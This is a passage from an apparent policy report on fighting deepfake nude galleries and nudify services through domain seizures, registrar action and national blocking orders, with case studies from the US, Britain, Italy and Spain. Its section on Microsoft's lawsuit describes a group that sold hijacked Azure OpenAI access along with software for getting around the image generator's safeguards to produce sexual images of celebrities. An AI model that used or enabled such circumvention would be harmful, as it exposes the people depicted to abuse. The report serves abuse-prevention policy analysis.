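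A body that reported galleries to infrastructure companies would also need to check that the complainant is the person in the picture, keep her name from the operator and show that the site is largely devoted to such images. One verified picture would justify asking the host to delete that file, but a hold on the whole domain name would require evidence about the rest of the site, and most of the other women pictured there will not have complained.

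Evidence against nudify services would be much easier to collect, because an analyst could record their advertising without waiting for a victim to come forward. The workload would also be manageable, since ISD counted 181 sites, some of them borderline, while the IWF dealt with 7,268 domains in 2025. A hopping list could also help, because operators who return under a familiar name want their old customers to find them.

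The notifier would also need a legal standard. The IWF applies British law, and companies in other countries accept its findings because CSAM is illegal almost everywhere. Laws on nudify tools still vary, but a notifier could assess sites against the EU's new ban, and providers elsewhere could act on its reports under their own terms of service. Some sites would still pass because the ban does not cover bikini pictures.

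The film industry's agreement is a poor model for choosing the notifier, because the notifier has an interest in the outcome and nobody can check its secret reports. Nominet's model is publicly accountable, but it depends on an agency making these cases a priority. A charity that publishes its figures, as the IWF does, seems the best fit, provided someone funds it, as Public Interest Registry funds the CSAM alerts.

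The companies that matter most already have many of the procedures they would need. Namecheap takes verified reports from the IWF, and Cloudflare ends CDN service for sites dedicated to CSAM. Either could accept reports about nudify services by adding a category to its existing procedure. Reporting for galleries would take longer to set up, because the notifier would first have to develop a safe way to confirm who is in the pictures.

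## Court-ordered seizure of domain names

In a seizure, a judge orders a registry or registrar to hand control of a domain name to the authorities or to a private claimant. The provider must comply regardless of its terms of service or its opinion of the site. American prosecutors first used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize domain names in June 2026. They followed a procedure that the government had used since 2010 against piracy, counterfeit goods and child abuse material. Several of those earlier seizures went badly wrong, partly because judges had heard only one side.

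### How a seizure works

The site in the June case was a gallery of fake nudes of famous women. It had been online since 2007 and was reachable at two .com domain names. The U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) includes the full application, so outsiders can follow each step.

An agent of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency, first wrote an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts. It had to show probable cause, or good reason to believe that someone had used the domain names for a crime, which is a much lower standard than proof at a trial. The agent had interviewed one woman shown on the site, who said the images were fake and she had not consented to them. Most of the other evidence came from the site itself. Its front page described the pictures as digitally altered, and its terms invited any celebrity who was upset to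 get in touch. The agent took this as proof that the operators had not asked anyone beforehand. Users also appeared to have uploaded material under more than 1,000 screen names, so the agent argued that the operators had helped others commit the offence.

On 5 June, the agent swore to the affidavit by telephone before a magistrate judge in Newark, New Jersey, who issued the warrant that afternoon. The application was secret and *ex parte*, meaning that nobody appeared for the site. Advance warning would have let the operator send visitors to a new address before losing the old one. The agent also had to explain why an order forbidding the owner to dispose of the names would not be enough. The reasons were that the names could become available again and someone else could buy them, and that the abuse would continue in the meantime.

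The application was unopposed, so nobody tested its weak points. For example, the affidavit gives no upload date for the woman's images, although the site had been running for 18 years when publishing such images became a federal crime. A defence lawyer might have asked whether the images were uploaded before then. The prosecutors could have answered that the site was still publishing them.

The agent then had 14 days to serve the warrant on Verisign, the registry for .com. The warrant required Verisign to replace the domains' name servers with two that the government had chosen, to block any change or transfer, and to propagate the new records as quickly as practicable. Visitors would see a notice with the emblems of the agencies involved. A registry is also technically able to change name servers and lock domains on its own initiative.

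Prosecutors can serve a warrant on the registrar instead of the registry. *Seizure Warrant WORLDWIREDLABS.COM* (2023), an FBI affidavit, notes that either one can set a domain's name servers. A warrant from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona covers names controlled by the registrar Namecheap. For a .com name, the registry is usually the safer choice because it is in the United States and its entry overrides the registrar's.

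The owner may learn of the seizure only from the notice page. The standard warrant form, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) also used for a .org name, tells officers to leave a copy and a receipt with whoever they took the property from. That works well for a house search, but when officers serve a registry, the copy may go to the registry, and the owner's contact details may be false or hidden by a privacy service.

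### The owner's chance to answer

A seizure freezes a domain name, but the government takes ownership only through forfeiture, a separate proceeding that is the owner's main chance to object. Under American law, forfeiture can be criminal or civil.

| | Criminal forfeiture | Civil forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must prove | That a person is guilty, and that the name is connected to the crime | That the name is more likely than not connected to a crime; no conviction needed |
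| First formal notice | In the criminal charges | Usually within 60 days of the seizure |
| How the owner objects | By fighting the charges, or by asking the court to return the name | By filing a claim, usually within about five weeks of the notice |
| Government's deadline after that | None specific to the name | 90 days to file a case or return the name, unless a judge allows longer |

Prosecutors often cite both kinds of law so that they can use either. The Arizona warrant does this, and so does the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2026), which sought control of a Telegram channel that a Cambodian scam compound had used to recruit workers.

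The June warrant relies only on criminal forfeiture because the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not provide for civil forfeiture. The government therefore needs a conviction under the Act. But the man suspected of running the site was arrested in France, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States, and a French conviction does not seem to satisfy the Act's forfeiture clause. Verisign must keep the names locked until the forfeiture proceedings end, which may never happen. Prosecutors could seek civil forfeiture under another law, such as the money laundering statute.

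The owner could ask the court to return the names sooner, but he would have to state in writing that they were his. That is risky during a criminal investigation, which probably explains why few operators of abuse sites contest a seizure. In a civil case, the court may also refuse to hear a person who stays abroad to avoid American criminal charges. These obstacles matter little when the site is plainly criminal, but they make the lack of objections poor evidence that the government was right.

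### How far an American court can reach

Verisign has its headquarters in Reston, Virginia, so an American court can order it to change any .com name, wherever the site's owner, server and visitors are. One change in Verisign's database takes effect worldwide. Criminal forfeiture law also lets a court issue orders regardless of where the property is. The court still needs some connection to the crime, and in June the agent supplied one by noting that the site's host had been in New Jersey in about January 2026.

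The registrar's nationality makes little difference to whether US authorities can seize a .com name, because Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the .com registry, can redirect the name without the registrar's help. The same is true of .org names, whose registry, Public Interest Registry, is also in Virginia. In 2026, the FBI applied to seize a .com name bought through GMO, a registrar in Japan. A foreign court that wants a .com name needs the cooperation of an American company or court.

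Local prosecutors use seizures for similar reasons. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office took control of 70 linked scam domains after concluding that the scammers were probably in Russia, where it had little hope of recovering the money. Seizure has an advantage over suing the operator for a victim of NCII, because a court can order the domain disabled without knowing who owns it.

An American court has much less power over a domain name whose registry and registrar are both abroad. *Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, covers two names held through a German registrar, 1API, under the endings of Guernsey and the French island of Réunion. The judge could sign the warrant, but enforcing it probably depended on 1API's willingness to comply or on help from European authorities. The .ai ending belongs to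 Anguilla, but an American company, Identity Digital, runs its technical side, so a US court might try to act through that company.

Prosecutors can send a warrant for property abroad to the other country's authorities under a treaty, though this may take a long time. They can also ask the company directly. In the Telegram case, the Justice Department planned to start with the company's web portal for police requests. This approach is relevant to nudify bots on Telegram, which have no domain name to seize.

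A seizure, like a hold, leaves the files on the server, so the operator can publish them again under a top-level domain that the court can't control. The June case went further because the authorities also had a server and a suspect.

### The deepfake seizures of 2026

Italian police had first alerted American authorities to the gallery, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). American investigators then shared their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* (2026) lists the treaty powers that helped, including quick preservation of data and seizure of digital evidence.

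According to the Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026), the site held over 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with about 50 new uploads a day. It had 200,000 user accounts and nearly 4 million views a month. French police arrested a 47-year-old computer specialist in Nice on 10 June and seized his equipment and cryptocurrency worth €48,521, which prosecutors describe as advertising income. US authorities took over the two domain names a day or two later. The suspect was to stand trial in Paris on 7 July, charged with running a platform for illegal transactions, which carries up to seven years in prison, and with complicity in distributing sexual deepfakes.

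Many of the pictures were probably not made with AI, since the site opened long before image generators existed. That made no difference to the warrant, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers pictures made without AI.

The case also suggests that seizing one server may achieve little. On 5 May, the Justice Department told authorities in Paris about the site and handed over a server seized in the United States. A month later, both domain names still led to a working site. Either the operator had moved to another server, or the investigators had copied the first one and left it running. If he had moved, the arrest and the loss of the domain names probably did more to stop him than the loss of the server.

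The Manhattan seizure in September covered more sites but took less action against the people behind them. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026) describes the 12 sites as devoted almost exclusively to AI-generated NCII, which they openly advertised as deepfake pornography. The sites showed about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the investigation began with a single complaint from a woman who had found images of herself.

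The office acted under a court order and relied on a New York law that makes distributing intimate images without consent a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in jail. Nobody had been charged when the office announced the seizure, and *Domain names of 12 sites making 'deepfake' pornographic videos of celebrities seized* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that there had been no arrests. District Attorney Alvin Bragg told reporters that the people hosting such content were an important starting point, so the investigation may reach hosting companies.

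*New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Bragg also said the office could act on any image posted without consent if the website was accessible from Manhattan. Almost every website is accessible from there. Such a broad claim does little harm when applied to sites devoted to fake pornography of real people, but it would be more worrying if local prosecutors everywhere made it about material that is legal where its publisher lives. In practice, the limit is whether a registry or registrar will obey the local court. A New York order does not automatically bind a company in Virginia, although large American companies often comply with orders from other states.

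It is unclear whether any of these sites returned. The authorities' accounts date from the first days after each seizure, when an operator might still have been looking for a new name. The Manhattan office clearly expected operators to try to revive the sites, since it promised to keep monitoring them, and Greig reports that it would try to take down any that returned. No one had been arrested, so the operators were free to try. Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running, but he did not know how many. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale had found 38 dedicated publishing sites earlier in the year, so 12 is a substantial number, but the two groups may not overlap much.

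In October, American and French authorities used the same combination of seizure and arrest against a site that sold hacked intimate images and CSAM. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the United States seized two domain names while French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected of being the main administrator. The images were stolen rather than made with AI, but the case shows that the cooperation in June could be repeated.

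### Microsoft's suit over hijacked AI accounts

A private company can also get control of a domain name by suing the people who use it. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a service that sold access to hijacked AI accounts. The group had collected access keys belonging to paying customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, including some keys exposed on public websites. It sold the access along with software for getting around the image generator's safeguards. Buyers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

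Microsoft sued under laws against computer fraud, trademark infringement, racketeering and the circumvention of copyright protection, none of which is specifically about intimate images. It could sue because the group had misused Microsoft's systems and its customers' accounts. A woman shown in one of the pictures would have needed a different legal claim.

The court granted a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendants and let Microsoft take over a website central to the operation. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. The company must usually also put up money to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains. The court then holds a hearing on a longer injunction, and the defendants may attend. A website's owner therefore gets a hearing sooner than under a criminal seizure warrant, although defendants who hide their identity rarely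 attend.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. Greig therefore describes the case as a suit against six developers. Microsoft announced no arrests, but said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries. It also reported that the seizure had led members of the group to blame one another in their online chats.

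That is evidence that the trade was disrupted, but not that it stopped. A seller with working keys can open another website. Microsoft also cancelled the stolen keys, which cuts off the service itself and doesn't require a court order. The seizure was probably more valuable for the evidence it gave Microsoft about who was involved.

### Seizures that hit other people's sites

The government's earlier mistakes mostly date from its first years of seizing domain names in bulk. In June 2010, HSI's parent agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), began Operation In Our Sites, a campaign against piracy and counterfeit goods. ICE seized nine names at the start and 82 more in one action that November. The judges relied on agents' affidavits, much as the judge in Newark did.

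The largest error came in February 2011, in a related operation against child abuse material. ICE seized ten domain names, including mooo.com, which belonged to a free DNS service called FreeDNS. Anyone could put a personal page or a small business's site on a subdomain of mooo.com, and about 84,000 subdomains existed. The seizure redirected all of them to a government notice about child pornography. The name was restored within about two days, but some visitors kept seeing the notice for longer because of stored DNS records. The department later admitted that it had seized a "higher level domain name" by mistake.

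The missing safeguard was a check of what else depended on the name. A web search for subdomains of mooo.com, or one call to FreeDNS, would have shown that the domain was shared. FreeDNS could then have disabled the offending subdomain and left the others alone. The same mistake could happen with AI abuse services, because hosting platforms such as Vercel give customers free addresses under a shared name. If a nudify site used only such an address, seizing the shared name would also take down a huge number of unrelated projects.

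Microsoft repeated the error on a larger scale in June 2014. It obtained a secret order from a federal court in Nevada for 22 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company that gives customers a fixed hostname for a computer whose network address changes. Criminals were using some of these hostnames to control infected computers. Microsoft identified about 18,000 suspicious hostnames and planned to block them while letting all other traffic through.

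Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic, so the filter failed and legitimate hostnames stopped working too. No-IP put the damage at about 4 million hostnames and 1.8 million customers. By that count, the suspicious hostnames were less than half a percent of the total:

18,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.45%

Microsoft said it had fixed the problem by the next day, but No-IP's customers reported trouble for longer. Microsoft returned the domain names within days and settled the case in July, accepting that No-IP had not been knowingly involved in the malware.

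Two safeguards were missing. First, No-IP, an identifiable American company with an abuse team, had no notice and no chance to disable the hostnames itself. It said that Microsoft had never contacted it about them. Secrecy makes sense against a criminal who might flee, but much less against an intermediary with lawful customers. Second, the judge approved a measure whose apparent precision depended entirely on Microsoft's equipment, with no independent test of whether the company's filter would work under a full load.

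Seizures are now far more numerous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes More than 1,000 Internet Domains* (2026) announced the seizure, in three actions, of names used to stream World Cup matches illegally, an average of more than 330 names per action. Most such names probably lead only to pirated football, but a judge can hardly examine hundreds of sites one by one, so the government has to check for shared names before it applies.

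### Names held without a ruling

In two other cases, the government seized the domain names it intended to and held them for a long time without proving that the sites were unlawful.

In November 2010, ICE seized the domain name of Dajaz1, an American hip-hop blog, on the grounds that it linked to pirated songs. The blog's owner said that record labels and artists' representatives had sent some of those songs to promote them. If so, the government had mistaken promotional songs for pirated ones, and the owner could easily have pointed this out at a hearing. The owner filed a claim, which should have given the government 90 days to begin a forfeiture case or return the name.

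It did neither. Prosecutors secretly asked for more time, and the court granted it more than once. The owner's lawyer could not see the requests or the orders. The government returned the name in December 2011, after just over a year, and never filed a case. Court records unsealed in 2012 showed that ICE had been waiting for the recording industry to supply evidence. The deadline was not an effective safeguard because the owner had no right to see or oppose the extensions.

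Rojadirecta was a Spanish website that linked to live sports broadcasts on other sites. ICE seized its .com and .org names in early 2011, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. American authorities could seize the names because both registries were in Virginia. The site's owner asked a federal court in New York to return them while the case continued. The judge refused in August 2011, partly because visitors could still reach the site at domain names with other endings, so the owner's hardship was not substantial enough.

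Under this reasoning, the seizure was tolerable because it didn't work very well, and a less resourceful owner might have had a better case. The government dropped its forfeiture case in August 2012, citing recent court decisions, and returned both names about 19 months after seizing them. No court had ruled on the main question of whether linking to somebody else's stream was a crime. Rojadirecta lacked the safeguard of an early hearing on that question with both sides present.

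The 2026 seizures of deepfake galleries raise fewer legal doubts, because the statutes behind them clearly cover such images and the sites advertised themselves as deepfake galleries. The case against a nudify service would be less certain, as with Rojadirecta, because the service may not "publish" its pictures within the meaning of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If prosecutors seized such a site's name under that Act, the owner could make a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply, but would have no fixed date for making it.

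## Blocking orders to access networks and resolvers

A court can seize a domain name only if a company that controls the name obeys the order. If a site's registry, registrar, host and CDN are all abroad or refuse to act, a government can order access networks, the companies that connect its residents to the internet, to block the site. It can sometimes also give this order to public resolvers and to VPN services, which route a user's traffic through another server. The site stays online, and people in other countries can still use it.

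Most measurements of fast blocking concern football piracy in Italy and Spain, where rights holders want streams blocked before the match ends.

### Names and addresses

An access network can block a site by its name or by its numerical address. To block the name fakery.example, the network's resolver withholds the site's address or sends visitors to a notice. As with a hold, the whole site disappears, but only for people who use that resolver. They can switch to a public resolver, so some governments also send orders to companies that run them, such as Google and Cloudflare. The site's operator can get around the block by buying a new name.

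To block an IP address, the network drops all traffic to it. Visitors can't get around this block by switching resolvers, but they can with a VPN. The operator can also move the site to a new address and keep the same domain name, so customers may hardly notice.

Blocking an IP address also cuts off any other sites at that address, though sometimes there are none. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the addresses on several security blocklists hosted only one domain. If fakery.example has its own server, blocking that server's address may harm nobody else.

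But more than half of the nudify sites that ISD counted are behind Cloudflare, which puts many customers on the same IP address. A browser sends the site's name only after it has connected to that address, so a network that filters by address must block all the sites there or none. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* shows how much the damage to other sites depends on the provider. OONI is a non-profit that measures internet censorship through tests that volunteers run on their own connections. The last column is calculated from its counts for January to June 2026.

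| Provider's network | Blocked addresses | Domains affected | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

Amazon gives many customers their own IP addresses, while Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace have large numbers of customers share a few. The number of domains per address also varies widely within Cloudflare, which its average doesn't show. During most match broadcasts, Spanish networks cut off over 400,000 domains within an hour by blocking between four and 20 addresses, an average of at least 20,000 domains per address.

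### British powers

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act partly through fines. Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than two percent of the total. Much of Ofcom's early enforcement has concerned small services, most of them overseas.

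Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures" against services that ignore it. These can cut a service's British income, for example through payment and advertising companies, or block the service in Britain entirely. The service must still be breaking its duties under the Act. For an interim order, Ofcom has to show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait until its investigation ends. Griffiths writes that this takes about as much evidence as a full order.

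A site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors itself, because it is then no longer in breach, although the operator could reopen it the next day. Ofcom also cannot get an order just because a site hasn't paid a fine. If a nudify site's only breach is its failure to check visitors' ages, it could add age checks and go on making fake nude images of women. Griffiths would like Parliament to allow orders against sites that have withdrawn but could easily return, and against sites that don't pay their fines. He also wants the law to make clear that an order can extend to new copies of a site without another hearing. In his letter, he doesn't mention any disruption order obtained so far.

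The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets a judge order a registry or registrar to suspend a domain name, or order a company that allocates network addresses to prevent access to an address. A suspended name stops working everywhere, not only in Britain. According to Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act*, the government wanted these powers because foreign companies do not always accept informal requests from British investigators. Voluntary suspension remains the first choice for .uk names.

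The police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Gambling Commission can apply in England and Wales. Ofcom cannot. To suspend a name, the judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that:

- somebody is using the name for serious crime, or will do so;
- the case has a link to the United Kingdom, such as a British victim;
- suspension is necessary and proportionate;
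- the name will stay reachable without an order, or acting without one would seriously hinder the fight against the crime.

A crime is serious if an adult with no previous convictions could reasonably expect at least three years in prison for it. It also counts if it involves violence, brings in substantial money or is the work of many people with a common purpose. Making one fake nude would probably not meet this test, but a nudify service with thousands of paying customers might meet it because of its profits.

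An order lasts up to 12 months, and a judge can extend it repeatedly. Officers may apply for one without telling the site's owner. Anyone affected, including the owners of other sites at a suspended address, can later ask a judge to change or lift the order. But the judge can forbid the company that receives the order from disclosing it, so those owners may not know why their sites have gone down. British officers can also serve an order on a registrar abroad, though they may find it as hard as American prosecutors do to make the registrar comply.

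These powers need secondary legislation before they take effect. The Home Office expected it in place by the end of November 2026, but Nominet describes that date as provisional. The court procedure is ready, since part of the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) will start on the same day as the powers. Even if the government met that date, the orders are too new to have a record against nudify sites.

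### Thirty minutes in Italy

Italy has gone furthest in dropping prior review to speed up blocking. On its Piracy Shield platform, rights holders report domain names and IP addresses used for pirate streams, and access networks must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the networks nor AGCOM, the regulator in charge of the platform, assesses a report before the block takes effect. The rights holder must submit evidence and is responsible for its accuracy.

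AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy for *90th Minute* and checked it against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider. They found that 3,782 requests blocked 42,654 domain names and 10,918 IP addresses between February 2024 and early June 2025. By January 2026, the totals had reached over 65,000 names and about 14,000 addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*.

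In its first month, the platform blocked a Cloudflare IP address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a rights holder reported a Google subdomain on which Google Drive and YouTube depend. Both services were blocked for several hours, and cached DNS records prolonged the effects into the next day. The second block targeted a domain name, so blocking by name can also disrupt lawful services when someone reports the wrong one.

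Smaller blocking mistakes last longer. Sommese and colleagues looked for sites that nobody had reported but that depended on something blocked in June 2025. They found 7,114 domain names and manually checked the 1,931 that still responded. Of these, 617 were related to streaming, 804 were unclear, and 510 were unrelated, including the websites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Blocks on only 131 IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 unrelated cases.

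This comparison is biased in favor of name blocking because the researchers assumed that every name a rights holder reported was a pirate site. Their count would therefore not include a mistake like the Google one. Their figures for address blocking are also minimums, because they could not see every domain.

Sites caught up in the blocking stayed affected for about 320 days on average, partly because IP addresses pass from one user to another. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address from the German host Hetzner and lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked for a replacement without knowing that Piracy Shield had blocked the first address. Address owners had leased out 453 addresses after Piracy Shield blocked them, and only two of those had come off its blocklist.

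At first, Italy had no procedure for correcting such errors. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they must show that the name or address isn't being used for anything illegal, and the process can take up to five days. They also have to find out about the block, which since 2025 they can do on an AGCOM page that checks one name or address at a time. By June 2025, only 152 addresses, or 1.4 percent, had come off the list. More than half of the names had, but probably to free up space rather than to correct errors, because the platform was built to hold 18,000 names.

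It is unclear how much piracy the blocking prevented. Of 6,630 blocked domain names with usable records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Sommese and colleagues see this as possible evasion, though sites behind a CDN also change addresses routinely. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports that a University of Padua study found signs of a reduction in piracy. Both findings could be right, because a viewer who loses the stream in the middle of a match may give up even if it returns an hour later.

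### Cloudflare against AGCOM

In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to stop resolving the listed domain names and block traffic to the listed IP addresses, or otherwise make the content inaccessible, according to Pekic (2026) in *Italy*. Cloudflare resisted joining the platform and challenged the platform in court. AGCOM fined it €14.25 million, about one percent of its worldwide turnover. One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. She had earlier called for the platform to be suspended because of its mistakes.

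In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell give Cloudflare's view that Piracy Shield protects large rights holders at the expense of everyone else online. The company appealed against the fine on 8 March 2026. The regional administrative court of Lazio dismissed its case in full on 24 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*.

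The measurements support Cloudflare's complaint about collateral damage, but Cloudflare is also the company that could most easily avoid it. As a CDN, it can stop delivering one customer's site without affecting others at the same address, which an access network that filters by address cannot do. Cloudflare has a stronger objection to the Italian system, which would require it to cut off a site within half an hour, worldwide or at least for Italy, based on the claim of a company with a financial interest. A court order against one named nudify site, with the evidence attached, would be much less demanding.

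### Match days in Spain

In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona, Spain, ordered access networks to block addresses linked to pirated broadcasts of LaLiga, the top Spanish football league. The first reported blocks came in February 2025, and a month later the league's president said the blocking covered around 3,000 addresses every weekend.

OONI compared tests from Spain with tests from Germany to find the blocked addresses, then looked up which of 9.2 million domains pointed to them. It found 554,507, or about six percent. They included the Australian Senate's site, several national Amnesty International sites, and Australia's register for gamblers who want betting companies to turn them away. One network, Digi, intercepted encrypted connections with a false certificate as well as dropping traffic.

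The total is uncertain. OONI did not try to open every site from every network, and for matches before 4 May it relied on lookups made later. The count also includes the pirate sites the league was targeting. But volunteers tested only some of the possible addresses, so OONI probably missed others. The figure is not comparable with the 510 Italian sites, which researchers had opened and classified one by one.

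Most Spanish networks began blocking shortly before kick-off and stopped soon after the final whistle, so an unrelated site was typically down for hours at a time. In Italy, it might be down for most of a year. France also limits how long its blocks last, and its regulator has checked reports before the networks act. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit probably explains why France has had few complaints. French lawmakers have since approved immediate blocking.

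The Spanish league has also tried to stop people from avoiding the blocks. In February 2026, the league and the broadcaster Telefónica reportedly obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites for users in Spain. Both VPN companies said nobody had told them about the proceedings.

### From football to nudify services

An order to block a football stream has to take effect during the match, because the stream loses nearly all its value when the match ends. A nudify service will usually still be there next week, so an authority has time to look at the site, write to its host and CDN, and find out who else uses the address. The workload is also much smaller. At Italy's average of 87 blocked domain names a day, ISD's entire list of 181 sites would take about two days to block. Some victims need help within hours, but blocking the tool does not remove a picture that is already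 spreading.

The Spanish time limit is harder to copy for nudify services because, unlike a football match, they have no set end. A block on one would have to last for months, long enough for its IP address to pass to an innocent customer or for someone else to buy an abandoned domain name. In Italy, 119 of the domain names still blocked had been re-registered since the block. An order against a nudify site therefore needs an expiry date even more than an order against a football stream does.

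Blocking domain names is better suited to these services than blocking IP addresses, because most of them share addresses with lawful sites and they depend on customers who remember the name. But loyal customers have a reason to learn how to get around a block. Sommese and colleagues cite a study of a Dutch court's order against The Pirate Bay, a permanent site with a well-known name, which found no change in the share of the population using it. The Pirate Bay case is probably a closer precedent for a nudify service than any football case.

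A national block also helps some victims more than others. If a woman fears that a classmate or colleague will make a fake nude of her, a block may at least deter him, because he probably lives in the same country. If an online gallery has already published one, a British block hides it from people in Britain, but people abroad can still see it.

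## What happened after earlier takedowns

MrDeepFakes went offline permanently in May 2025, after an unnamed provider stopped serving it. The closure took effect everywhere at once, unlike a national block. It also let researchers study displacement, the movement of users or operators to other sites or providers after a takedown. If the site's users went elsewhere, the provider's decision achieved much less than it seemed to.

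### What disappeared with MrDeepFakes

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on the site's public pages, collected in late 2023. The site then had about 43,000 videos showing some 3,800 people. Only 1,880 users had posted these videos, but visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. More than half of the threads in the site's forum concerned tools for making deepfake videos. The closure therefore removed an archive, a meeting place for a large audience and a source of help for beginners.

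MrDeepFakes itself resulted from an earlier ban. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum, and attracted little activity until interest in sexual deepfakes rose in 2021. A successor might also take years to grow, so a study covering only a few months could miss it.

SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* calls the closure a milestone but also "one small brick removed from a towering wall". The charity, which runs a British helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse, points to 35,000 AI models for making synthetic sexual content. Closing a video site does not affect those models, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times.

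### Three sites that stayed open

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined posting on three other sites before and after MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act only a week earlier, on 28 April, so the study treated the two events as one. It counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the event.

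The researchers do not name two of the three sites they studied. Site A is a forum with a section for fakes and deepfakes, mostly of people who are somewhat well known. Site B is an image board where users label their own uploads, and the researchers studied the labels "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, where they read 1,000 opening posts on a board for sexual requests. Of these posts, 86 percent asked somebody to make a fake sexual image. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

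A simple comparison of posts before and after the event would be misleading, because a whole site may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake section until April 2025:

expected posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

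The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) add up to one, and none can be negative. Suppose two comparison sections have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and receive 2,000 and 1,000 posts in a week after the event. The expected number of posts in the deepfake section is then 1,600. If it actually receives 2,300, the gap is 700.

To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, then ranked the sections by this ratio. If the event made no difference, each of the 27 sections is equally likely to rank first, so the deepfake section has a 1 in 27 chance (0.037) of doing so.

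| Section | Average gap, posts a week | Rank in placebo tests | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, sexual requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on site A is about half the section's average weekly posts over the study period. It is about a third on the 4chan board and a little over a tenth in site B's "AI-generated" category. The changes in site B's other two categories could easily be due to chance.

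Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mostly moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it.

### Other explanations for the rise

The timing on site A does not fit that conclusion well. Posts there began to exceed the expected number in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. When the researchers moved the assumed date of the event to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the ratio used in the placebo tests rose from 79 to 635, so the data fit a change in March far better than one at the end of April. Some users may have anticipated new laws, but few can have known in March that a provider would drop MrDeepFakes in May.

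An incident had taken all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April. The comparison boards went down too, which partly controls for the outage, but different groups of users may have returned at different rates. The statistical evidence is also weaker than for the other sites. With only ten boards in the test, the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still count the result as significant because the board ranked first among the ten.

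The 4chan board was also probably not a substitute for MrDeepFakes. MrDeepFakes claimed to accept only videos of celebrities. Han and colleagues found that it did not enforce this rule, but most of the people in its videos were well known. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague is probably not looking for celebrity videos.

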